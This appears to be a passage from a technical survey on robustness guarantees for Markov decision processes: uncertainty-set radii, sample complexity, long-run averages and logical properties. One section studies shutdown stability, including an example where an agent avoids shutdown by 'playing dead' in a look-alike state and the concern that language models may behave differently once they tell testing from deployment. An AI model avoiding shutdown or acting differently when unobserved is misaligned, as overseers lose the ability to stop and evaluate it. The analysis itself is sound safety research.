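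In one dimension, the constants are known. Suppose the robot arm that moves halfway to its target misses its intended position by a random error between −1 and 1 cm, with the same distribution everywhere. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions on a line is the area between their cumulative curves. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, 1,000 measurements are enough to keep the gap between the true and estimated curves below 0.043 everywhere, with 95% confidence. Since the errors span 2 cm, the radius is 2 · 0.043 = 0.086 cm, and the earlier Wasserstein bound limits the loss in value to 0.14. If the engineer instead records the errors to the nearest 0.01 cm and uses TV, there are 201 possible outcomes, the radius is 0.27 and the limit on the loss is 7.1.

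### Guarantees that do not require coverage

Covering the true MDP is enough to guarantee performance, and Ramani's 2026 paper proves this for any distance with a suitable concentration bound. If the distance also controls convergence of distributions, and the radius shrinks to zero as data accumulate, the robust value converges to the optimal value of the true MDP.

Coverage is not necessary, though. Let V be the robust value function of the policy π, and let p be the true row for state s and action π(s). Petrik and Russell show that V is a valid lower bound on the policy's true value if, at every state,

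min over q in U(s, π(s)) of Σ q(s′) V(s′) ≤ Σ p(s′) V(s′)

The lower bound holds if the set contains a row whose mean next-state value is no higher than the true row's, even if the true row lies outside the set. For the earlier nominal row (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), with next-state values of 10, 6 and 0, the worst mean in the TV ball of radius 0.1 is 7.2. A true row of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) is at TV distance 0.2, outside the ball, but its mean is 9.3, so the lower bound still holds.

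A set that covers the true row bounds the error for every policy and every value function at once, but the guarantee concerns only one of each. If V were known before anyone looked at the data, one application of Hoeffding's inequality per row would be enough, without the factor 2^|S|. With values between 0 and 10 and 1,000 samples per row, the allowance for error in the mean next-state value would then be 0.59 for 10 states and 0.68 for 100. The TV balls that cover the true rows allow for errors of up to 0.83 for 10 states and 1.98 for 100.

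V is not known in advance, because it depends on the uncertainty set. Petrik and Russell examine an intermediate case in which the engineer knows only the order of the states from best to worst. Then only |S| sets of next states matter (the best state, the best two, and so on), so |S| replaces 2^|S| in the formula. For 100 states, the TV radius falls from 0.198 to 0.083. They present this case mainly to show how loose the standard bound is, since the order is usually unknown too.

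In their own Bayesian method, the engineer starts with a prior distribution over possible rows and updates it with the data. The simplest Bayesian set is a ball around the average row of the updated distribution, with the smallest radius that leaves out at most α/(|S||A|) of the probability. In their example, a row has three possible next states, which occurred 3, 2 and 5 times in 10 samples. With a uniform prior over rows, a ball containing 90% of the probability has a TV radius of about 0.25, while the standard bound for this one row gives 0.47. The earlier paper *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2018) also found that Bayesian sets can give much tighter lower bounds on a policy's return.

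Petrik and Russell's algorithm, RSVF, shrinks the sets further by adapting them to the value function:

1. Start with one candidate value function.
2. For each row, use samples from the updated distribution to find a level that the true mean next-state value exceeds with the required probability.
3. Choose a small set that contains, for every candidate so far, a row whose mean is at or below that level.
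4. Solve the robust MDP with these sets. If they are also pessimistic enough for the resulting value function, stop. Otherwise add that function to the candidates and return to step 2.

The final sets can exclude the true rows with high probability and still give a valid lower bound, but the guarantee depends on the prior. The standard bound holds for any true MDP over repeated datasets, whereas a Bayesian guarantee holds on average over the MDPs that are plausible under the prior, given the observed dataset. A badly chosen prior can therefore make the Bayesian guarantee false.

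Simulations in Ramani's thesis also suggest that the coverage formulas give larger radii than necessary. One simulation used a random MDP with 30 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.9. For 90% confidence, the thesis's TV formula, which differs slightly from the one above, gives a radius of 0.88 with 30 samples per row. With 10 samples, the radius exceeds 1, which permits every possible row. Ramani then tried smaller radii and counted how often the policy's true value was at least its robust value. With 30 samples, this held in nearly every trial at some of these radii, and the policy lost less than 5% of the best possible value. Once the radius was large enough for this to hold in every trial, increasing it further made the policy worse.

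A TV budget shared among the actions at a state gives a better robust value than separate balls of the same radius, but it has to cover the combined errors in all the rows. If each of 5 actions needs a radius of 0.083, the simplest safe choice for the shared budget is their sum, 0.42, and the adversary may then use all of it on one action. Ramani finds that, among the sets in the thesis with the same coverage guarantee, those with separate balls have the best robust value.

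### Data requirements when the radius is fixed

Much of the literature on robust reinforcement learning fixes the radius in advance and treats the centre of the ball as unknown. It studies the sample complexity of the robust problem, which is the number of samples a learner needs to find a policy whose robust value is within ε of the best. More data locate the centre more precisely but do not shrink the ball. Ramani's 2026 paper stresses that such results are not comparable with bounds on the radius, because their goal is a good policy for the worst MDP in the ball, while the goal of bounding the radius is a good policy for the true MDP.

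Panaganti and Kalathil proved some of the first bounds of this kind. For TV, their bound on the total number of samples grows like |S|²|A|/((1 − γ)⁴ε²). With 10 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, their formula requires about 100 million samples per row, mostly because the constants in the proof are loose. They suspected that the extra factor of |S|, which is absent from bounds for ordinary reinforcement learning, might come from their method of proof.

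It did. According to *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, later work found the best possible rate for TV, which apart from constants and logarithms is

|S||A|/((1 − γ)²ε²) × min{ 1/ρ, 1/(1 − γ) }

For radii up to 1 − γ, the robust problem's sample complexity has the same rate as ordinary reinforcement learning, |S||A|/((1 − γ)³ε²). For larger radii, the robust problem needs less data because a TV adversary can send the agent to the worst state with probability ρ at every step. The advantage of being in a good state then lasts only about 1/ρ steps, so errors about the distant future matter less.

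KL behaves differently, because the adversary can make rare outcomes much more frequent and the learner has to know which ones exist. The relevant quantity is p∧, the smallest positive probability in the nominal MDP. The November 2026 paper proves new bounds on both sides. Take γ = 0.9 and p∧ = 0.01, and again ignore constants and logarithms:

- For radii below 0.01, the smaller of (1 − γ)² and p∧, learning a robust policy takes about as much data as ordinary reinforcement learning.
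- At a radius of 0.25, it takes at least 3 times as much. The upper bound is roughly 50 to 100 times as much (the paper states it in two slightly different forms), where the best earlier bound was 1,000 times.
- From log(1/p∧) ≈ 4.6 upwards, the adversary can put all the probability on any outcome in the support. The learner then only needs to find out which outcomes are possible, and the number of samples grows like |S||A|/p∧, whatever the accuracy ε.

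The amount of data needed therefore first rises with the KL radius and can fall again at the largest radii. These results don't help an engineer choose a radius, because one that makes learning easy may cover the wrong environments.

### When the deployed environment differs from the sampled one

Sampling bounds cover only estimation error, which is the distance between the estimate and the environment that produced the data. If a policy learned from a simulator is used in a factory, we cannot measure how the simulator differs from the factory by running the simulator more.

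Ramani's 2026 paper separates these errors in a bound on the loss from using a robust policy in a new environment. One term depends on the radius and can shrink to zero as data accumulate. The other measures the mismatch between the sampled and deployed environments and does not depend on the sample size. With TV, the triangle inequality gives a similar split for the radius. If the estimates are within 0.083 of the simulator's rows and the factory's rows are within 0.05 of the simulator's, a radius of 0.133 covers the factory. The tight bound then allows a loss of up to 5.5 at γ = 0.9. Even unlimited simulator data would only reduce the radius to 0.05 and the bound to 3.1. KL radii cannot simply be added this way.

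An engineer has to get the radius of 0.05 from a source other than the simulator. Panaganti and Kalathil treat the radius as a design parameter that represents the gap between simulation and reality. Huang and colleagues likewise call it a model parameter and do not claim that a ball around the estimate covers the true distribution. The engineer can still base the choice on evidence.

One way to choose the radius is to translate physical knowledge into distances. If breakdown rates at comparable factories range from 0.005 to 0.03 and the nominal rate is 0.01, the TV radius for Fast should be at least 0.02. For a robot arm, the engineer can run the simulator at the highest and lowest plausible friction, and at values in between, and measure how much the rows change.

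Past deployments can also guide the choice of radius. If a company has measured the distance between simulator and reality at 19 earlier sites, and the next site is as typical as the others, the new distance is at most the largest of the 19 with probability 95%. These measurements are noisy, though. Two estimates of the same row, each based on 1,000 samples drawn uniformly from 10 next states, typically differ by about 0.05 in TV.

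With some data from the deployed environment, the engineer can also compare policies trained at several radii, as Ramani did in simulation. If the engineer picks the radius whose policy performed best, they need fresh data to estimate how well that policy works.

A radius that is too small makes a policy look safer than it is. Ramani constructs an MDP in which planning with a radius of zero, using only the estimated probabilities, performs at least as well as predicted with probability 0.5 for every odd sample size and at most 0.75 for every even one. More data may shrink the shortfall, but the probability of one stays at least 0.25. Panaganti and Kalathil show that when the environment itself differs from the one that produced the data, the worst-case performance of a non-robust policy can be as bad as that of a random one.

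A radius that is too large makes the guarantee uninformative and the policy too cautious. Suppose that Careful never breaks the robot and only the breakdown rate of Fast is uncertain. With a radius of 0.01, the operator chooses Fast and expects at least 8.47. If the real rate is 0.06, Fast is worth only 6.49, which is 1.51 less than Careful. With a radius of 0.05, the operator chooses Careful, which is worth 1.17 less than Fast if the real rate is 0.01. If these are the only two possible rates, Careful has the higher average value when the chance of the 0.06 rate is above 44%. An operator who thinks that chance is 10% and still uses the larger radius gives up average value to protect against the worst case.

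The engineer may sometimes find it easier not to choose a radius. Fast keeps a value of at least 8 as long as its breakdown rate stays below 0.028, which corresponds to a TV radius of about 0.018. The engineer can compute this threshold first and then ask people who know the factory whether a breakdown rate of 0.028 is plausible, which they can answer without knowing what total variation is.

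## What a guarantee over a distance ball covers and what it misses

Small changes in an MDP cause small changes in discounted value, but they can cause large changes in other properties, such as long-run average reward. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step forever, and a perturbation gives it a probability of 0.0001 per step of failing permanently, after which it earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, its discounted value falls from 10 to 9.99. Its long-run average reward per step falls from 1 to 0, because any positive probability of failure per step makes eventual failure certain.

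These properties depend on different numbers of steps. If the rows of two MDPs differ by at most τ in TV, then under a fixed policy the probability of any event determined by the first k steps differs by at most 1 − (1 − τ)ᵏ. This follows from the overlap argument of Lobel and Parr. With τ = 0.0001, the bound is 0.001 for 10 steps, 0.095 for 1,000 and almost 1 for 100,000. Discounting limits the change in value by giving late steps little weight. At γ = 0.9999 the late steps matter much more, and the machine's value falls from 10,000 to 5,000.

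### When long-run averages change gradually

One condition that prevents sudden jumps is an unchanged support, meaning that the perturbation neither adds nor removes possible outcomes. Chatterjee proves this by writing the discounted share of time that a process spends in each state as a ratio of two polynomials in the transition probabilities. Each term has a non-negative coefficient and multiplies at most |S| probabilities. If no probability changes by more than a factor of 1 + r, each polynomial changes by at most a factor of (1 + r)^|S|, and their ratio by at most the square of that. With rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward therefore changes by at most

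(1 + r)^(2|S|) − 1

The discount factor does not appear in this bound, so the bound still holds in the limit of no discounting. It also covers long-run conditions such as visiting a certain state infinitely often.

The bound guarantees a small loss only if the model is very accurate. With 10 states, changing every probability by 1% of its size permits a loss of 0.22. Chatterjee also calculates how accurate a model must be for its optimal policy to stay within ε of optimal in the real system. With 10 states, a smallest positive probability of 0.01 and ε = 0.1, no transition probability may be off by more than about 0.000012. An example in the same paper shows that the actual loss can grow in proportion to the number of states.

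Meggendorfer and colleagues show that a change of support can make long-run values jump only if it alters which states the process can reach. In their example of a jump, a process moves to one final state with probability p, to another with probability p², and otherwise stays where it is. If the first final state is an accident, the probability of ever reaching it is 1/(1 + p) for every positive p, but 0 for p = 0. An adversary can bring this probability arbitrarily close to 1 by making p small, but no p makes it equal to 1, so this uncertainty set has no worst member. If every row in a closed, sa-rectangular set has the same support, a worst member always exists.

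The ability to recover is another safeguard, and it works even when new outcomes appear. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (Boone, 2025) defines the diameter of an MDP as the expected travel time from one state to another by the quickest route, maximized over all pairs of states. The original robot's MDP has an infinite diameter because the robot can never leave Broken. If the operator can attempt a repair at every step in Broken, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, the robot needs 10 steps on average to return to Working.

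A finite travel time limits the loss. Let g be the best long-run average in the nominal MDP, and let h(s) be the head start that an agent gets from beginning in state s. They satisfy

g + h(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) }

If an agent can reach the state with the largest head start in at most T steps on average, the head starts differ by at most T, because the agent loses at most 1 per step on the way. A change of τ in a row then changes the sum by at most τT. Take a policy that picks maximising actions in the nominal MDP, and average the equation over the states it visits in the perturbed one. The head starts cancel, apart from the error in the rows, so the policy's long-run average is at least

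g − ε − τT

where ε is the largest change in any reward. The same reasoning shows that no policy can average more than g + ε + τT.

For the repairable robot, always choosing Fast and repairing every breakdown gives an average of 0.909. If the breakdown rate rises from 0.01 to 0.06 and the repair rate falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the average falls to 0.455. The loss is 0.455, which is within the bound of 0.5. The bound does not cover a policy that never attempts a repair, which has an average of 0.

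A KL adversary can remove this safeguard by making every repair fail once the radius reaches log(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* requires the KL radius to stay below log(1/(1 − p)), where p is the smallest positive transition probability. A KL ball never adds transitions, and below this limit it cannot remove any, so every nominal path between states remains possible. For the robot, p is 0.01, so the radius must stay below about 0.01005.

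For TV and Wasserstein balls, the same paper proves that the best guaranteed average is the same from every starting state at any positive radius. The guarantee can still jump at radius zero. Without repairs, the robot's guaranteed average is 0 at every positive TV radius, although always choosing Careful earns 0.8 in the nominal MDP. The jump shows up in the head start from Working, which the paper bounds by 1/δ for a TV radius of δ. At δ = 0.001, a robot that always runs Careful collects 800 in total before it breaks, but this finite total adds nothing to an average over infinitely many steps.

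The set of optimal policies can change abruptly even when values change gradually. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) gives an example with two policies whose long-run averages are 2 and 2 + θ. The second policy is better when θ is positive, and the first is better when θ is negative. At θ = 0 the averages tie, and the first is better because it collects more reward at the start. So no policy is exactly optimal throughout a ball around θ = 0, however small the ball, but a guarantee that one is nearly optimal can hold. Boone and Tuynman's learning algorithm treats near ties as ties, and its chance of recommending a wrong policy shrinks to zero. It can certify its recommendation after finitely many steps only if exactly one policy satisfies the Bellman optimality conditions.

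### Whether an agent still accepts shutdown

Shutdown has no deadline, so a small change might prevent the agent from ever reaching it. Gunter and colleagues study this risk because an agent that seeks power, by almost any definition, will avoid being switched off. They mark some states as shutdown states, which the agent can never leave, and consider all near-optimal policies for a known reward function.

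Their stability theorem starts from an MDP M in which all these policies shut down within N steps on average. In a perturbed MDP M′, the limit rises to at most N + 1 steps if two conditions hold, for some δ that depends on M:

- its Hausdorff distance from M, based on the bisimulation metric, is below δ;
- in M′, every other state is at a distance of more than √δ from every shutdown state.

The second is the isolation condition, which limits how much probability a perturbation can divert from a shutdown state. If it diverts probability m to some other state, the Wasserstein distance between the original and perturbed transition rows is more than m√δ. That distance can be at most about δ for matching states, so m must be below about √δ.

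A small m then adds little time before shutdown. If shutdown takes at most N steps on average from every state, and at most m of each row's probability moves, the new average is at most N/(1 − Nm), provided that Nm is below 1. This bound equals N + 1 when m = 1/(N(N + 1)), which is about 0.0001 for N = 100. An agent that shuts down with probability 1/100 at each step reaches the bound, since lowering this probability to 1/101, a change of about 0.0001, adds exactly one step. Because m can be as large as √δ, guaranteeing at most one extra step when N = 100 requires a δ of about 10⁻⁸, on a scale where the largest possible distance is 1.

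Without isolation, the theorem fails. Suppose an agent in a state called Task can finish its work by method A or method B. Both pay 1 and shut the agent down, and waiting pays nothing. In the perturbed MDP, method B still pays 1 but leads to a state called Sleep. There the agent can choose an action that pays 0.001 per step and returns it to Task with probability 0.001. With γ = 0.9, the distance between Sleep and shutdown is 0.0019, and so is the distance between the two MDPs. But method B is now worth 1.017, compared with 1 for method A, so the optimal agent picks B every time and never shuts down. Replacing 0.001 with a smaller positive number brings the MDPs as close together as we like.

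Gunter and colleagues call this behaviour "playing dead", after digital organisms that did something similar in evolution experiments. In their version, every transition to shutdown leads to the look-alike state instead. No policy can then reach shutdown, so their version shows a change in the environment more than a choice by the agent. In the example with two methods, shutdown remains available and the agent still avoids it.

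The bisimulation metric does not detect the danger because it compares only rewards and transitions, not whether a state counts as shutdown. An analyst could add a fixed amount to the distance whenever exactly one of the two states is a shutdown state. Sleep would then be far from shutdown, and the perturbed MDP would fall outside a small ball. This makes the theorem easier to apply, but the guarantee does not cover environments with states that resemble shutdown, such as sleep.

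### A bound for language models and other fixed policies

Nobody can check that a language model is nearly optimal for a known reward, so Gunter and colleagues prove a separate result for a fixed policy, which is the model itself. A state consists of an embedding (the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model) and facts about the world that the model has no access to. An action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The result requires that moving an embedding by a distance x changes the action probabilities by at most bx in total.

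The property is now the probability of ever reaching shutdown, and the size of a perturbation is

½ |S| b × (total distance moved by the embeddings) + (total absolute change in transition probabilities)

For small enough perturbations, the shutdown probability falls by less than the size of the perturbation times

1/(1 − λ) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × (number of shutdown states)

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix restricted to the states from which the agent can still reach shutdown. The closer λ is to 1, the longer the agent can take to shut down.

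This probability can rise suddenly. Adding a tiny chance of shutdown at every step makes an agent that would never shut down certain to do so eventually. The probability cannot drop suddenly, provided that shutdown stays permanent in the perturbed MDP. If the agent had even a tiny chance of restarting in a state from which it never shut down again, the share of time it spends shut down would fall from 1 to 0, like the machine's average reward.

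The bound is loose. Suppose an agent shuts down with probability 0.01 per step, so λ = 0.99, and there is one shutdown state. The multiplier is then 100 · 101 = 10,100, so the bound allows a perturbation of size 0.00001 to lower the shutdown probability by about 0.10. If the perturbation is a leak into a state from which the agent cannot reach shutdown, the actual drop is 0.0005, about 200 times smaller.

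The bound is even weaker for real language models because they have an enormous number of possible inputs. With a million states and b = 1, moving a single embedding by 0.00001 gives a perturbation of size 5, for which the bound is useless. The approach still has practical advantages, since engineers can estimate the nominal shutdown probability by running the model many times and can measure the distance between the embeddings from testing and deployment. Gunter and colleagues expect this distance to grow as models become better at telling the two situations apart, which would weaken the guarantee when people need it most.

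Besides the small size of the permitted changes, they list two limits that apply to both results:

- Shutting down eventually does not make an agent safe. Adding a 1/N chance of shutdown to every transition makes any agent stop within N steps on average, and it may do harm before then.
- An agent can resist shutdown for a while and still count as safe.

The theorem for near-optimal policies may also not apply to an agent that has learned a goal other than the one its developers rewarded, because its policy need not be close to optimal for the reward function they analysed. For future work, Gunter and colleagues suggest a stricter property, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt's shutdown instructability, which requires, among other things, that the agent always shuts down when asked.

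### Logical properties

Engineers who verify systems often write requirements in temporal logic, such as "the robot avoids every hazard until it reaches the goal". Oakley and colleagues define robustness for such properties. The perturbation space of a Markov chain contains every chain with the same states and any transition probabilities. The analyst picks a subset of this space that includes the original chain. The original chain is robust if replacing it with any other chain in the subset lowers the probability of satisfying the property by at most δ.

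Measuring the drop in probability avoids a problem with yes-or-no requirements. If a robot must reach its goal with probability at least 0.95 and its probability is exactly 0.95, even the smallest harmful change breaks the requirement. If the guarantee instead allows a drop of up to δ = 0.02, the same change has little effect on whether it holds.

The definition extends to a fixed policy in an MDP, where only the rows the policy uses matter. The analyst also decides what an attacker can change. Oakley and colleagues study attackers who control either certain states or certain transitions, and who either can or cannot create new outcomes. In all cases, no single probability can change by more than a fixed amount.

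In one test, a robot crossing a 5 × 5 grid reached its goal within 200 steps more than 95% of the time before any attack. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 who could create new outcomes at 5 of the 25 states reduced this to almost zero. An attacker who controlled 3 states and could not create new outcomes reduced it only to 85%. The attackers also controlled different numbers of states, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of new outcomes. A 3 × 3 grid shows that effect more directly. The robot originally could never enter a certain hazard cell, and the attacker's best move was to open a way into it. In a warehouse, this could mean removing a barrel that blocks a stairwell.

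The bound again depends on the property's time limit. If the robot must reach a goal within 6 steps, a TV change of 0.01 per row can lower its probability of success by at most 1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.059. Over 200 steps the bound is 0.87, so the analyst needs to search for the actual worst case. Oakley and colleagues also attacked one state at a time to rank the states by importance. An engineer can use this ranking to decide which transition probabilities to measure more carefully or protect.

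### When a ball does not match real change

A ball contains every change up to a certain size, but real changes usually have a cause that determines which changes occur together. A ball can therefore leave out a likely environment. Suppose humid weather raises the robot's breakdown rate from 0.01 to 0.02 at each of its 50 stages. The row distances then sum to 0.5, so this MDP is far outside the ball that limits the sum to 0.05. That ball guarantees a success probability of at least 0.574, but the robot in humid weather succeeds with probability 0.364. The ball does include an MDP in which one stage has a breakdown rate of 0.06 and the others stay at 0.01, although such a change may have no physical explanation.

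The ball that lets each row change by at most 0.01 contains the humid MDP, which is also its worst case. But the same worst case is far too pessimistic for other causes. Suppose a drone flies 25 stages out and 25 back, with a crash rate of 0.01 at each. A steady wind lowers the rate to 0 in one direction and raises it to 0.02 in the other, so the drone's success probability barely changes, from 0.605 to 0.603. The worst MDP in the ball has a headwind both ways, and its success probability is 0.364.

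If engineers know the cause of the change, they can build the uncertainty set around it, for example by letting a single wind speed determine all the rows. This couples the rows and can make the worst case hard to compute. The elliptic sets of Ma and Huang are a compromise that uses the likely direction of change but still treats each row separately.

Suppose the price of a share can fall, stay the same or rise, with nominal probabilities (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). A trader expects a large purchase to push the price up and change this row to (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), a TV distance of 0.1 away. A TV ball around the nominal row needs a radius of at least 0.1 to include the shifted row. An elliptic set can instead contain every row whose distances from the nominal and shifted rows add up to at most 0.12.

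| Value of down, same, up | Nominal mean | Worst mean in the ball | Worst mean in the elliptic set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 (a rise helps) | 10 | 9.6 | 9.96 |
| 12, 10, 8 (a rise hurts) | 10 | 9.6 | 9.76 |

Both sets protect the trader against a harmful rise in price, but if a rise helps the trader, the elliptic set nearly excludes the harmful fall that the ball includes.

Ma and Huang derive a formula for the worst row in such a set, so the method doesn't have to search for it at each step. They tested the method on real financial data with simulated market impact, trading both single assets and several at once. Its Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, was higher than that of a standard trading strategy and existing reinforcement learning methods, and it stayed robust as the trades grew larger. The method did not trade in a live market, so these results depend on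 how well the simulation reproduces the effect of a trade on the price.

The set also depends on the trader's estimate of the direction. If a large purchase sometimes causes a fall, a narrow elliptic set may exclude environments where this happens. Ma and Huang acknowledge that even their smaller set can contain unrealistic rows that make the policy too cautious. The set can also include outcomes that are impossible in the nominal MDP.

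### What a guarantee must state

To check a guarantee, someone must be able to tell whether it applies to a particular environment. For the robot that is Working or Broken, every part of this complete statement affects the result: "In every MDP with these two states, the same actions and rewards, and each transition row independently within TV 0.05 of its nominal row, always choosing Fast from Working has a discounted value of at least 6.49 at γ = 0.9."

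| Part | In this statement | Effect of a different choice |
|---|---|---|
| States | Working and Broken | If the real robot also has a state called Worn, TV is undefined and the statement does not apply. |
| Distance | TV, with new outcomes allowed | If 0.05 refers to the full sum of differences, the guaranteed value is 7.60. |
| Radius | 0.05 for every row | At 0.01, the guaranteed value is 8.47, but fewer environments qualify. |
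| Linked or separate variation | Each row varies separately | For the robot with 50 stages, sharing the 0.05 among all rows raises the guaranteed success probability from 0.045 to 0.574. |
| Property | Discounted value at γ = 0.9 | The guaranteed long-run average is 0, and the guaranteed probability of surviving 10 steps is 0.54. |

The statement should also list what stays fixed, which here includes the rewards. It should name the policy covered or specify that the guarantee covers all near-optimal policies, as the shutdown theorem does.

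For discounted value with separate rows, the engineer can publish a lower bound V(s) for every state along with the claim. Anyone can then confirm the claim by checking for each state that V(s) is at most the reward plus γ times the lowest average of V over the permitted rows. For Working, the check is 6.49 ≤ 1 + 0.9 · 0.94 · 6.49, and the two sides are equal up to rounding.

The shutdown theorem of Gunter and colleagues specifies the distance and the property, but proves only that a suitable radius δ exists. Anyone who wants to use it to decide whether a particular deployment is close enough to the tests first has to work out δ for the MDP in question.
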